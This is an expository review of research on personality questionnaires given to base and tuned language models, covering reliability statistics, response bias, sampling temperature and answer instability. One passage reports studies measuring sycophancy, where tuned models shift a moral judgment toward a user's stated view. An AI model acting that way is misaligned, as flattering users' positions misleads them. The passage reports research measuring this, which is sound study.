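Small tuned models did not pass every test either. None of the three known to have fewer than 10 billion parameters met the researchers' standard for separating the five traits. Flan-PaLM 8B had a same-trait correlation of 0.69, but that was only 0.23 higher than its different-trait correlations. The gap was 0.15 for Llama 2-Chat 7B and 0.09 for Mistral 7B Instruct.

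The results for criterion validity were more mixed. For example, the base versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral did not show the human link between extraversion and good mood. In PaLM 62B, openness correlated negatively with creativity, the opposite of the human pattern. But its agreeableness scores related to aggression roughly as human scores do, and on this trait it did as well as the tuned models of its size or larger. Its alpha was also highest for agreeableness, at 0.67.

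Serapio-García and colleagues left the base models out of their later experiments, which included only models with sufficiently reliable scores. In these experiments, they told models to be, for example, "extremely" talkative or silent. They also had the largest tuned model of each family write social media posts, and found an average correlation of 0.67 between questionnaire scores and the personality that a text-analysis program detected in the posts. This figure comes from four tuned models given prompts that described the wanted trait, so it is not evidence about base models, although people sometimes cite it to show that personality tests predict how language models behave.

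### Size made a difference only after tuning

In the tuned Flan-PaLM family, the average same-trait correlation was 0.69 at 8 billion parameters, 0.87 at 62 billion and 0.90 at 540 billion. The lowest alpha for any trait rose from 0.75 to 0.95 over the same range. Llama 2-Chat improved sharply between 7 and 13 billion parameters and then levelled off.

In the base versions of Llama 2, the average same-trait correlation stayed near zero, moving from −0.01 to 0.00 with a tenfold increase in model size. McDonald's ω did rise, from a little over 0.2 in the 7-billion-parameter model to between 0.4 and 0.5 in the largest. That is still far below 0.70, and the increase is hard to interpret because λ₆ did not rise with it.

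The evidence on size in base models is thin because only one family, Llama 2 from 2023, allows a clear comparison. The researchers tested base PaLM at only one size. Mixtral differs from Mistral in architecture as well as size, because it is a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The Llama 2 results do show that size alone was not enough to produce coherent answers in this format.

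### Why PaLM 62B's scores barely varied

PaLM 62B failed in a different way from the other base models. On each BFI trait, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of its scores were identical, so at least half of the 1,250 simulated respondents, who included a gardener, a truck driver and a law student, had exactly the same score.

Its reliability statistics are also inconsistent. Alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67, but λ₆ was between 0.92 and 0.99 and ω rounded to 1.00 on every trait. The items were therefore closely related, but their relationships didn't match the scoring key.

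A model that ignores the content of the items could produce this combination. Suppose it gives the same number to all 60 items of a trait, and that number changes only with the wording of the prompt. Anyone who knows its answer to one item can then predict all the others, so λ₆ is close to 1. But the scorer reverses the answers to the reverse-keyed items, which makes them move in the opposite direction and cancel part of the total. If *d* is the number of ordinary items minus the number of reverse-keyed ones, then

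α = (60/59) × (1 − 60/d²)

Alpha is 0.59 with 36 ordinary and 24 reverse-keyed items, 0.06 with 34 and 26, and −0.68 with 33 and 27. Changing the keying of three items can therefore move alpha across nearly the whole range that PaLM 62B showed, even when there is no personality to measure.

This does not prove that PaLM 62B answered in this way. If it had always done so, all its scores would also have been perfectly correlated between tests, positively or negatively, unless switching the answer scale from accuracy to agreement changed its responses. But response bias would explain the low alpha, the high λ₆ and the identical quartiles together. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) argues that response bias is a problem in tuned models too.

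### A stable trait can have an alpha of zero

When people as different as a gardener and a truck driver get identical scores, the researchers' statistics count this as failure. But it might also look like evidence for a stable disposition, because if a model has a trait of its own, the biography should not matter much. A small invented example shows how the statistics produce this result.

Two models answer three extraversion items under four biographies. Reverse-keyed answers have already been reversed. Model A gives extraverted answers under every biography, with slight variation from item to item. Model B's extraversion depends entirely on the biography.

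| Biography | Model A: answers | Model A: score | Model B: answers | Model B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 5, 4, 4 | 4.33 | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| **Alpha** | | **0** | | **1** |

Model A's three items each have a variance of 0.25, for a sum of 0.75. Its totals are 15, 13, 13 and 13, and their variance is also 0.75, so alpha is (3/2) × (1 − 0.75/0.75) = 0. For Model B, the item variances add up to 7.5 and the variance of the totals is 22.5, so alpha is 1, a perfect score. Alpha is therefore higher for Model B, which has no default level of extraversion, than for Model A, which has a stable trait.

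The reason lies in what reliability means in classical test theory, the standard framework for such tests:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of error)

The "true scores" here are the respondents' levels of the trait. If all respondents have the same level, the numerator is zero, however small the error.

A longer test does not solve the problem. A hypothetical model scores about 4.5 on a trait measured with 60 items. Its answers to single items vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its true level varies across biographies with a standard deviation of only 0.02. Its scores would stay within about 0.07 of 4.5 two-thirds of the time, which is very stable by any ordinary standard, but their reliability would be 0.09, within the range found for Mistral 7B.

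Psychologists have met the same difficulty in laboratory tasks, and Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) named it in *The reliability paradox*. *Reliability and statistical power* illustrates it with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. Blue ink is harder to name when the word is "red" than when it is "blue". The effect appears readily even in small samples, but a person's score on one occasion is often a poor guide to their score on the next. When people differ little from each other, a task cannot rank them consistently. *Are we capturing individual differences?* concludes more generally that reliability depends on the sample of respondents as well as the measure.

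For example, the tuned model Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, a version of Flan-PaLM with a different balance of model size and training data, never changed its answers to two of the IPIP-NEO items across all 1,250 prompts. Although these answers were perfectly stable, the researchers had to delete both items before calculating reliability, because the calculation does not work for an item without variance.

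The correlation between the two tests has the same weakness. A model that scores 4.5 for extraversion on both the IPIP-NEO and the BFI is completely consistent, but if only noise separates its simulated respondents, the correlation is zero. In classical test theory, the correlation between two tests cannot be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so if both reliabilities are 0.05, the ceiling is also 0.05. Llama 2's alphas were near zero, so its convergent correlations had to be near zero as well, and the two results count as one piece of evidence.

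The design therefore measures how well a model keeps to a description. Testing for fixed traits with the same statistics would require different models as respondents, so that differences in their fixed traits could supply the variance. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Personality Without Persons?* and ask whether Big Five questionnaires capture differences between models.

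### What the objection leaves standing

PaLM 62B's other results do not fit a fixed trait, which would explain a low alpha. If the prompt had not affected its answers, its scores would have been unrelated both within and across traits. Instead, the average correlation between *different* traits was 0.29, ignoring signs, against 0.05 for the same trait. Two unrelated sets of 1,250 scores would give about 0.02. PaLM 62B's scores changed together from prompt to prompt, but they did not distinguish the five traits well, so its extraversion score, for example, was a poor measure of extraversion.

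The link between its agreeableness and aggression scores is the best evidence for the opposing view, but the opposite result for openness and creativity weakens it. Response bias could also produce the link if the agreeableness scale has more reverse-keyed than ordinary items and the aggression scales do not, because a shift towards high-numbered answers would then lower the agreeableness score and raise the aggression scores.

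For Llama 2, correlations between different traits average 0.02 to 0.03, which is the chance level, so they are no evidence of confusion between traits. λ₆ was also near its chance level. With 60 unrelated items and 1,250 respondents, it would be about 0.05, because a regression on 59 other items always finds some accidental pattern. In 14 of the 15 results for Llama 2, λ₆ was between 0.05 and 0.12 and alpha was between 0.00 and 0.07, so knowing how a simulated respondent answered 59 items was practically no help in predicting the sixtieth. The exception was openness in the 70-billion-parameter model, which had an alpha of −0.63 that is hard to explain.

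The independence between Llama 2's answers to different items is odd for a model that always gives its most probable answer. The prompts for different items shared a biography, an introduction and a scale, and any general effect of these should have made the answers rise and fall together, as PaLM 62B's did. Near ties between the options could explain the independence, since a trivial change of wording would then change the most probable option for some items and not others. Random sampling would explain it too. The researchers say the constrained decoding they used for Llama 2 returned the most likely option, but a program that drew an option at random, in proportion to its probability, would produce similar answers whenever the probabilities were spread out. They scored PaLM 62B directly from its probabilities, but it also differs in its training and ran at reduced numerical precision,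 so comparing the two models can't show whether sampling caused the independence.

Under either explanation, the models could still have a weak leaning in their underlying probabilities, which would show in their average scores. A model with a real tendency towards extraversion should score above 3 on both tests, agreeing with the ordinary items and disagreeing with the reverse-keyed ones. Alpha and the correlations cannot detect this pattern, so a fixed trait in Llama 2 or Mistral remains possible but unsupported.

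The comparison with tuned models also still partly holds. Llama 2-Chat received the same biographies as Llama 2, and its answers varied coherently from one biography to another. The biographies therefore contained enough information for a model of that size to use, even though most of them only list hobbies and jobs. The base models did not use that information in this format.

### Instructions for models that had not learned to follow them

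The prompt format may be the main reason. Every prompt contained an instruction to respond in a certain way, followed by something to rate. Tuning trains a model to treat such sentences as requests, whereas a base model only continues them as text. The scoring method hides this difference because it uses only the probabilities of the permitted answers, even if they are all tiny.

Serapio-García and colleagues come close to this explanation. They observe that reliability and validity improved along with the models' performance in reading comprehension, question answering and reasoning, and they suggest that the same mechanisms explain both. If so, a low alpha in a base model partly reflects poor test-taking. Training on instructions is not enough to produce a high alpha, though, since Mistral 7B Instruct reached only 0.29 to 0.53.

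Earlier results suggest that base models can use a description. In Caron and Srivastava's experiment, even BERT and the smallest GPT-2 reflected some of a writer's personality when given a short self-description. Llama 2 70B has several hundred times as many parameters, so it probably has at least as much of this ability. But those self-descriptions were about personality, and the PersonaChat biographies mostly are not, so the two studies differ in content as well as format.

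A closer comparison comes from Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*. They chose base models to simulate people answering opinion surveys. They placed a long first-person life story before the survey, as the answer to "Tell me about yourself", rather than instructing the model to play a part. The survey answers then continued the same person's words. A base model also wrote the stories. One narrator, in their sixties, remembers growing up poor in the backwoods and having powdered drink for breakfast.

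Compared with other ways of describing a person in the prompt, the life stories brought the distribution of answers up to 18% closer to that of real respondents on three Pew Research Center surveys, and improved measures of consistency by up to 27%. The surveys covered politics, food and technology, not personality. Moon and colleagues also considered tuned models "completely unsuitable" for the task, because they gave short, evasive life stories and then chose only positive and helpful answers. That reverses the ranking in the personality study. Since each life story supplies a character, the results again show the ability to keep to a character.

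The two procedures also differed in that Moon and colleagues asked their survey questions in series, while Serapio-García and colleagues presented every item separately. This avoided very long prompts, in which untuned models tend to concentrate on the most recent text. But it also removed a source of consistency that human respondents have, which is that the same person answers every item. A base model that starts afresh each time has only the biography to go on, and a biography that mentions a love of gardening could describe a talkative writer on one item and a quiet one on the next.

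## Six small base models compared with their tuned versions

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) left out the biographies and gave base models a text to continue. It compared six small base models with their tuned versions: LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion parameters), LLaMA-3 (8 billion), Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion and 7 billion), Mistral (7 billion) and OLMo2 (7 billion). The tuned versions gave less variable and more socially desirable answers, but it is harder to say what this implies about the base models.

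### The prompts and the 27 runs

Han and colleagues gave each model the BFI and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which covers self-control and goal-directed behaviour. The prompt contained a request for a rating, the scale from "1 - Disagree strongly" to "5 - Agree Strongly", the statement and an instruction to reply with a single number. For base models only, they added a last line, "My rating is". A number naturally continues that line, so a base model can answer without having to follow the instruction.

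The researchers started the prompt with "You are a helpful assistant", "Respond to instructions" or no opening text. They combined these three options with three temperatures and three runs, which gave 27 answers per item and 1,188 BFI answers per model. They don't list the temperatures in their description of the set-up. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on tuned models, used 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and cited the earlier study as a precedent.

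This mainly tests whether a model repeats its answers. The item wording, scale order and number labels stayed the same, so the results can't show whether a model would give the same answers with the scale reversed. Two of the openings also suggest that an assistant is about to speak, which hints at who is writing. But the prompts include no biographies, so the scores are closer to a model's default than those of the simulated respondents in the PaLM and Llama 2 study.

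A base model can also continue "My rating is" with an invalid answer, such as "based on the following" or "10". Base models probably gave more such answers than tuned models did. Han and colleagues don't say how they handled them, either in their description of the set-up or in the appendix that lists the prompts. Dropping invalid answers would leave some scores averaged over fewer items, so they would vary more, while replacing them with the midpoint would make the scores vary less.

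### Higher openness and agreeableness, lower neuroticism

Han and colleagues compared the two groups with a logistic regression, which estimates the odds that a set of scores came from a tuned model. The regression included standardized scores for all five traits and self-regulation. The last column below, calculated from their coefficients, shows how those odds change when one score rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

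| Trait | Coefficient | 95% interval | p | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.48 | 0.74 to 2.22 | < 0.001 | 4.4 |
| Agreeableness | 0.74 | 0.03 to 1.44 | 0.041 | 2.1 |
| Extraversion | −0.12 | | 0.739 | 0.89 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.61 | | 0.089 | 0.54 |
| Neuroticism | −1.20 | −2.00 to −0.41 | 0.003 | 0.30 |

The paper also describes tuned models as about 1.5 standard deviations higher in openness, 0.5 higher in agreeableness and 1 lower in neuroticism. These figures look like a loose reading of the coefficients, which measure changes in log-odds, not differences between average scores. The direction of the shifts is more certain than their size. Zierahn and colleagues, who tested 244 models, also found that tuning moved scores towards socially desirable traits.

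The regression used 324 sets of scores, 27 from each of 12 models. But those models make up only six pairs from four model families, so any claim about small models in general rests on a small sample.

The shift also doesn't mean that the base models were closed-minded, disagreeable or anxious. Random answers average 3 on every trait, so a base model with no profile would look less open, less agreeable and more neurotic than a tuned model with a flattering one. But a general increase in agreement can't explain the whole pattern, because agreeing with most of the neuroticism items raises the neuroticism score, and the tuned models scored lower on that trait.

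### How much the scores varied

The researchers compared the spread of scores using Levene's test, which checks whether scores tend to lie farther from the middle of their group in one group than in the other. The tuned models' scores varied less in openness (p = 0.01), conscientiousness (p = 0.006), and extraversion, neuroticism and self-regulation (p < 0.001 for all three). The difference in agreeableness was not significant (p = 0.54).

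The paper gives two different figures for the reduction. Its introduction reports that "variability" fell by 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation, without naming the measure. A figure caption reports a fall of 60–66% in median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the scores from their median. This measure does not depend on how far out the most extreme scores lie, so it can fall much more than the standard deviation does. For example, if the scores 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 become 2, 2.8, 3, 3.2 and 4, the median absolute deviation drops by 60% and the standard deviation by only 9%.

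The lower percentages may therefore refer to the standard deviation. The caption may instead name the wrong measure, since a 40.0% fall in standard deviation is the same as a 64% fall in variance. But a 45.1% fall in standard deviation would be a 70% fall in variance, which is outside the caption's range. The abstract and lay summary of the 2026 conference version of *The Personality Illusion* describe tuned models' answers as more stable but give no percentage. Until the measure is clear, the safest conclusion is that the spread fell substantially on five of the six scales.

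It is also unclear whether the test measured variation within each model or differences between models. Han and colleagues describe the analysis as a check on repeated answers to the same input, but they compare the base models as a group with the tuned models as a group, and they don't mention first removing the differences between models, openings and temperatures. If those differences stayed in, six base models with steady but different profiles would also have produced a wide spread, and the result would be weak evidence about the stability of any one of them.

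### Why a base model's scores might vary more

The simplest explanation is that base models have weaker dispositions. If a model gives about equal probability to quiet and talkative writers, its sampled answers will vary between the two. Tuning the model to speak as one character would reduce this variation.

Another explanation is that small base models have trouble with the format. A model that fails to connect the statement with the scale chooses a digit on some other basis. On the web, "My rating is" often introduces the score in a film or product review, which might make a 4 or a 5 likely whatever the statement was. Researchers could check this with statements that have an obvious answer, such as "A week has seven days". If a base model's ratings of these statements varied as much as its ratings of "Is talkative", the format would be the main problem.

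A narrow spread wouldn't prove that a model had understood the items, because averaging random answers also narrows the spread. A respondent who picks digits at random has a standard deviation of 1.41 on a single item, but only 0.50 on the average of the eight extraversion items. About two-thirds of its extraversion scores would fall between 2.5 and 3.5. Comparing the base models with random answers, as well as with the tuned models, would therefore be useful.

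The third explanation concerns the output probabilities. Software applies a temperature T by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. In the invented example below, one model answers one item at three temperatures.

| Temperature | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 3.50 | 1.12 |
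| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 3.70 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 3.88 | 0.48 |

The model ranks the five answers in the same order each time, but the standard deviation falls by 57% between the first row and the last. Suppose tuning keeps this ranking but makes the model more confident, so that its probabilities at temperature 1.0 match the second row. The tuned model will then vary less than the base model at every temperature, although both prefer the same answers. Using the same temperatures for both groups, as Han and colleagues did, doesn't remove this effect.

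Whether greater confidence counts as a stronger disposition depends partly on the purpose. A user who samples one answer will see a more predictable model. But if tuning makes the model more confident about every multiple-choice question, the change isn't specific to personality. The result for agreeableness suggests that confidence isn't the only factor, because a general increase should have reduced the variation in that trait too, unless the tuned models also differed more from each other on it. Reading the probabilities directly, as in log-probability scoring, would show how much of the difference comes from confidence and how much from a change in which answers the models prefer.

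### Differences between one base model and another

If each base model had a disposition of its own, its scores should differ from those of other base models by more than they vary from run to run. The relevant figure is the share of the variance that lies between models:

share = variance between models / (variance between models + variance within models)

Han and colleagues plot each model's average scores with 95% confidence intervals, but they don't report this share. The plots can't replace it, because a confidence interval shows how precisely the researchers know an average, and more runs make it narrower. With 27 independent runs, the interval extends only about 0.38 standard deviations to each side of the average. If two models' averages were one standard deviation apart, their intervals would not overlap. But if the researchers compared one run from each, the model with the lower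 average would still score higher about 24% of the time.

Zierahn and colleagues found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance. Their 244 models came from 49 families and included both base and tuned versions, so the figure doesn't describe small base models alone. Still, such a low figure makes it less likely that the six base models had clearly separate personalities that a Big Five questionnaire could detect.

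### Weaker links with self-regulation

People who are conscientious, agreeable, open and emotionally stable tend to report better self-regulation. Han and colleagues looked for these links in base and tuned models separately, using Big Five scores to predict self-regulation. The table gives the regression coefficients with 95% intervals. The coefficients are probably in points on the questionnaire's raw total. The paper describes the self-regulation scores as standardized, but the coefficients are too large for that.

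| Trait | Base models | Tuned models | In people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 7.6 (3.8 to 11.4) | 12.3 (9.2 to 15.4) | Positive |
| Agreeableness | 6.6 (2.7 to 10.5) | 11.4 (8.7 to 14.0) | Positive |
| Openness | Not significant (p = 0.068) | 15.2 (11.6 to 18.9) | Positive |
| Neuroticism | Not significant (p = 0.543) | −16.3 (−20.3 to −12.2) | Negative |
| Extraversion | Not significant (p = 0.324) | 23.3 (19.1 to 27.6) | Mixed |

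The two links in the base models are among the better signs that their answers were related to the content of the items. A tendency to choose high numbers is unlikely to have caused the links, because they appeared on agreeableness and conscientiousness. Ordinary and reverse-keyed items are almost balanced for those two traits, so such a tendency would barely affect their scores. It would affect openness most.

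They are still weak evidence for a disposition. If one or two of the six models gave more favourable answers to all the questionnaires, the pooled data would show a link even if the scores never moved together within any single model. The contrast with tuned models is also less clear for these two traits than for the others. Judging by the published intervals, the gap is only about two standard errors for each. Random noise in the trait scores would also flatten the base models' slopes, so a smaller coefficient may not mean a weaker underlying link.

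The tuned models' stronger links may not reflect a more human personality either. Their strongest link was with extraversion, where human studies disagree. If a model simply gives the more admirable answer, and does so more reliably in some runs than in others, all its desirable traits will rise and fall together. Zierahn and colleagues found a similar pattern across their models. Four of the Big Five traits merged into a single factor, with correlations of at least 0.92.

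*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* offers a possible reason. It reports that standard items contain obvious clues to the trait they measure, which let models recognise the trait and answer in a socially desirable way. Rewriting the items to make the trait less obvious made the models' answers to items for the same trait less consistent. Some of the coherence that tuning adds could therefore come from models getting better at recognising what a questionnaire measures.

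### Questionnaire scores and behaviour in tuned models

Han and colleagues gave their behavioural tasks only to tuned models. They chose 12, the six small ones and six larger ones, because tuned models had more stable questionnaire scores than base models. The tasks included a card game that rewards or punishes risk, a word-sorting test for stereotypes, and factual questions on which the model rated its own confidence. To test sycophancy, they had the model judge a moral dilemma, then showed it the same dilemma with a user arguing for the opposite answer.

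About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from human studies, compared with 50% expected by chance. For example, agreeable people tend to be more sycophantic. Higher agreeableness scores were also associated with more sycophancy in the larger tuned models, but with less in the small ones. Instructions to be agreeable strongly raised agreeableness scores but had little consistent effect on sycophancy.

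These results are a reason for caution about questionnaires, but the test was hard to pass. Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than about 0.20. The models also answered the questionnaires and did the tasks in separate conversations that shared only their settings, so there may have been little real variation in personality for the tasks to reflect.

To make the test fairer, Kocielnik and colleagues put the questionnaire and the task in one conversation with each of 11 tuned models. Big Five scores still predicted almost nothing. Only three of 88 correlations were significant, and only one of those was in the expected direction. Questions about the specific behaviour did better. For risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, the answers had an average correlation of 0.40 with what the models then did, similar to the figure for people. When the researchers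 moved the questions and the task into separate conversations, the link disappeared for sycophancy but remained for honesty and implicit bias. Some of the agreement within a conversation therefore came from the model's earlier answers, which were still in its prompt.

The study of questionnaires and realistic replies had a similar result. The five traits ranked in much the same order on two versions of the BFI, with an average correlation of 0.77 across eight models. The correlation between the full BFI and the models' probabilities for prepared replies to everyday questions was only 0.26. People's questionnaire scores did help predict which of those replies they would identify with, so the low correlation for models doesn't simply mean that the replies were unrelated to personality.

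## Answer habits and instability in tuned models from 1 to 685 billion parameters

Six pairs of models are too few to show how common unstable scores are or how they change with model size. Researchers have run much larger studies, but only on tuned models, so the results are only indirect evidence about base models.

That inference is strong for claims about measurement. If a questionnaire's scoring can turn a habit of choosing high numbers into an apparent trait, it will do so for any respondent with that habit, including a base model. The inference is weak for claims about the habit's strength and direction, because tuning changes how models answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes an earlier study by Tjuatja and colleagues of nine models, in which training on human feedback made models less sensitive to the wordings that bias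 people in surveys but more sensitive to other changes in the prompt.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, measured how well base and tuned models predicted the responses of 208,021 people in psychology experiments. Instruction-tuned models did slightly worse than their base models, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. In the Qwen family, this gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, so newer tuned models may be a poorer guide to their base models. However, two models can predict people equally well and still have different answer habits.

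### Separating a trait from an answer habit

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 tuned models. Of these, 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and 10 were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. They presented each item in a fresh conversation, and the open models always gave their most probable valid answer. They compared the models with 20,993 people who had taken the same test.

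The researchers counted each model as one respondent and put no biographies in the prompts, as a test for fixed traits requires. They assumed that an answer x has the following parts:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), θ is the respondent's level of the trait, and k is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b moves every answer up or down regardless of the item's content, and ε is random error.

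Over many items, the errors roughly cancel. Let F be the mean answer to the ordinary items and R the mean answer to the reverse-keyed items, before the scorer reverses them. Then:

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

A higher trait level raises F and lowers R, while a higher bias raises both. Subtracting the second equation from the first therefore removes the bias, and adding the two removes the trait:

θ = m + (F − R) / 2

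b = (F + R) / 2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.4 on the ordinary items and 4.0 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its trait estimate θ is 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2, which is close to neutral, and its bias b is 8.4/2 − 3 = 1.2, which is large. The score a researcher would report depends on the share p of items that are reverse-keyed, because ordinary scoring gives θ + (1 − 2p)b.

| Items in the test | Reported score |
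|---|---|
| Ordinary items only | 4.40 |
| 2 of 10 reverse-keyed (as in BFI openness) | 3.92 |
| 4 of 9 reverse-keyed (as in BFI agreeableness) | 3.33 |
| Half reverse-keyed | 3.20 |
| Reverse-keyed items only | 2.00 |

The same model could therefore look very open on one test and rather closed on another.

A strong answer habit can hide a leaning as well as imitate one, because a large bias b limits how far the trait estimate θ can be from 3. F and R must both lie between 1 and 5, so the distance of θ from 3 and the size of b can't add up to more than 2. A model that answers 5 to everything has a bias of 2, so its trait estimate has to be exactly 3, which doesn't show that the model is neutral.

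### How much of the difference between models was bias

If people differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F should have a low R. Someone who agrees with "I worry about things" will usually disagree with "I keep my cool". If respondents differ mainly in bias, F and R should rise together. With negligible random error, the correlation r between F and R gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

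share = σ_b² / (σ_θ² + σ_b²) = (1 + r) / 2

The table gives this correlation for each trait. The last column leaves out five models that gave the same answer to every item.

| Trait | 20,993 people | 56 tuned models | 51 tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
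| Neuroticism | −0.82 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Bias accounted for 9 to 16% of the variation between people and 81 to 90% of the variation between models. Without the five constant models, the formula still gives about 78 to 87%. Random answering can't explain the high share among models, because it would bring the correlation towards zero and the share towards 50%. Trouble with negation doesn't explain it either, because the correlations changed by no more than 0.08 when Meyer and colleagues left out reverse-keyed items that contained a negation.

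These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't mean that bias determined 81 to 90% of any one model's answers. The share would also be high if all 56 models had nearly the same trait level, and the models' trait estimates did cluster near the midpoint, whichever trait the items measured. So the result rules out large personality differences between these models on this test, but not a weak leaning shared by many of them.

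Four of the five constant models are small: a Llama 3.2 and a Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters each, SmolLM3 with 3 billion and Ministral with 8 billion. The fifth, TildeOpen, has 30 billion. Across all the open models, however, absolute bias declined only weakly with size. Its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, depending on the trait, and was not significant for any trait. Size would account for only about 2 to 6% of the variation in bias. With 46 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be significant, so a moderate decline remains possible.

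The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. The proprietary models' median bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion.

### Reliability that depends on the keying

Bias can also make a test look reliable, since it moves all the answers together. To show this, Meyer and colleagues added 24 scales and tasks on risk-taking to the five IPIP-NEO traits. Some of these 29 measures had no reverse-keyed items, while in others half the items were reverse-keyed. For tasks, "reverse-keyed" means that the options swap positions. In a choice between lotteries, for example, the risky one is sometimes A and sometimes B, so a model that always picks B doesn't look fond of risk.

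On tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally call excellent. On balanced tests, the average correlation between items was near zero, and alpha was as low as −0.52. Across all 29 tests, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation between items was −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people.

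The pattern held in all ten versions of the procedure, which varied whether earlier items were visible, whether the researchers used generated text or token probabilities, and whether they reversed the answer scale. It was also nearly the same for models above and below the median size of 7.5 billion parameters, which is the study's most direct evidence that small tuned models are not a special case.

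Serapio-García and colleagues found high alphas in several tuned models on the same IPIP-NEO, whose keying is nearly balanced. The two results don't conflict, because they calculated each alpha from one model's answers under different biographies. A tuned model can answer coherently as a gardener or a law student, even though the default answers of different models differ mainly in bias.

The answer habits were fairly stable. A model that favoured high numbers on some scales tended to do so on others, more within a questionnaire than between questionnaires and tasks. The habits were stronger on the risk tests than on the personality tests, with an average bias of 0.51 against 0.30 on scores rescaled to a common range. The researchers suggest that the training data contain more about personality tests, including typical patterns of answers. If so, the models' apparent skill with the IPIP-NEO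 comes partly from familiarity with it.

Meyer and colleagues doubt that tuning caused the bias, because training models to please users should push them all the same way, yet some leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones. If the researchers are right, base models should have such habits too, and the scores of PaLM 62B and GPT-Neo suggest that they do. But the researchers tested no base models, which they name as a limitation. Tuning could also produce different habits in different models, depending on the examples each developer used.

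### Reordered and reworded questions

The main analysis used one answer per item from each model, so it can't show how much a single model's answers vary. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) studied this variation with a test procedure called PERSIST. The abstract mentions 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters, and the conference version lists 29 models, two of them proprietary. Eleven are small, and none is a base model.

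The models answered the 44 BFI items and the 27 items of the Short Dark Triad, a test of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. The prompt asked for a single digit from 1 to 5. In the main experiment, the researchers asked the questions one at a time in a continuing conversation, in 250 random orders. In another experiment, they used 100 rewordings of each question, which a large Qwen model wrote and two of the researchers checked. Except in tests of written-out reasoning, the temperature was zero, so random sampling added nothing to the variation.

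The main measure was the standard deviation of a model's answers to one item across runs. It fell as model size increased (p < 0.001), but still exceeded 0.3 points in models with more than 400 billion parameters. An earlier version of the paper put this figure at 0.4. The paper shows values for individual models only on charts, so it doesn't give the exact difference between, say, a 2-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model.

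A spread of 0.3 is smaller than the paper's title suggests. A model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. A trait score averages several items, so its spread can be smaller. With nine items, it would be 0.1 if the answers varied independently and 0.3 if they all moved together. The item-level figure doesn't show which is true, so it is better evidence of unstable answers in large models than of unstable traits.

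Confidence doesn't fully explain why larger models varied less. The researchers recorded perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability of the chosen answer, so it is low when a model is confident. Answers tended to vary more when perplexity was higher (correlation 0.465), but perplexity had no significant relationship with model size (p = 0.934).

### What conversation history did to small models

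Tosato and colleagues compared a continuing conversation with a fresh one for each item to see how earlier questions and answers affected the results. They used the reworded questions, because order makes no difference when every question starts a new conversation. Keeping the history greatly increased variation in models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and reduced it in larger ones (p < 0.001 for both). The correlation between model size and the effect of history was −0.51.

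The result for larger models rests on only four models, and the p-value makes it look firmer than it is because the analysis counted each item of each model separately. The result for smaller models is more secure because it rests on 19 models.

One possible reason is that small models imitate the digits already in the conversation. A few early 4s would make later 4s more likely, and a different wording or order would start a run of different digits. A larger model might use the same history to infer what kind of respondent has been answering and stay consistent with it. The study doesn't test this explanation, but a small model's instability in a long questionnaire could come from the conversation as much as from the lack of a disposition. The main studies of base models avoided this problem by presenting each item separately.

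Rewording the questions caused more variation than reordering them in the four largest models. In the others, the difference was not significant (p = 0.244), although the earlier version reported that rewording caused significantly less variation. The researchers also adapted the items to suit a language model, for example by changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before, so the instability doesn't come only from asking a model questions about human life.

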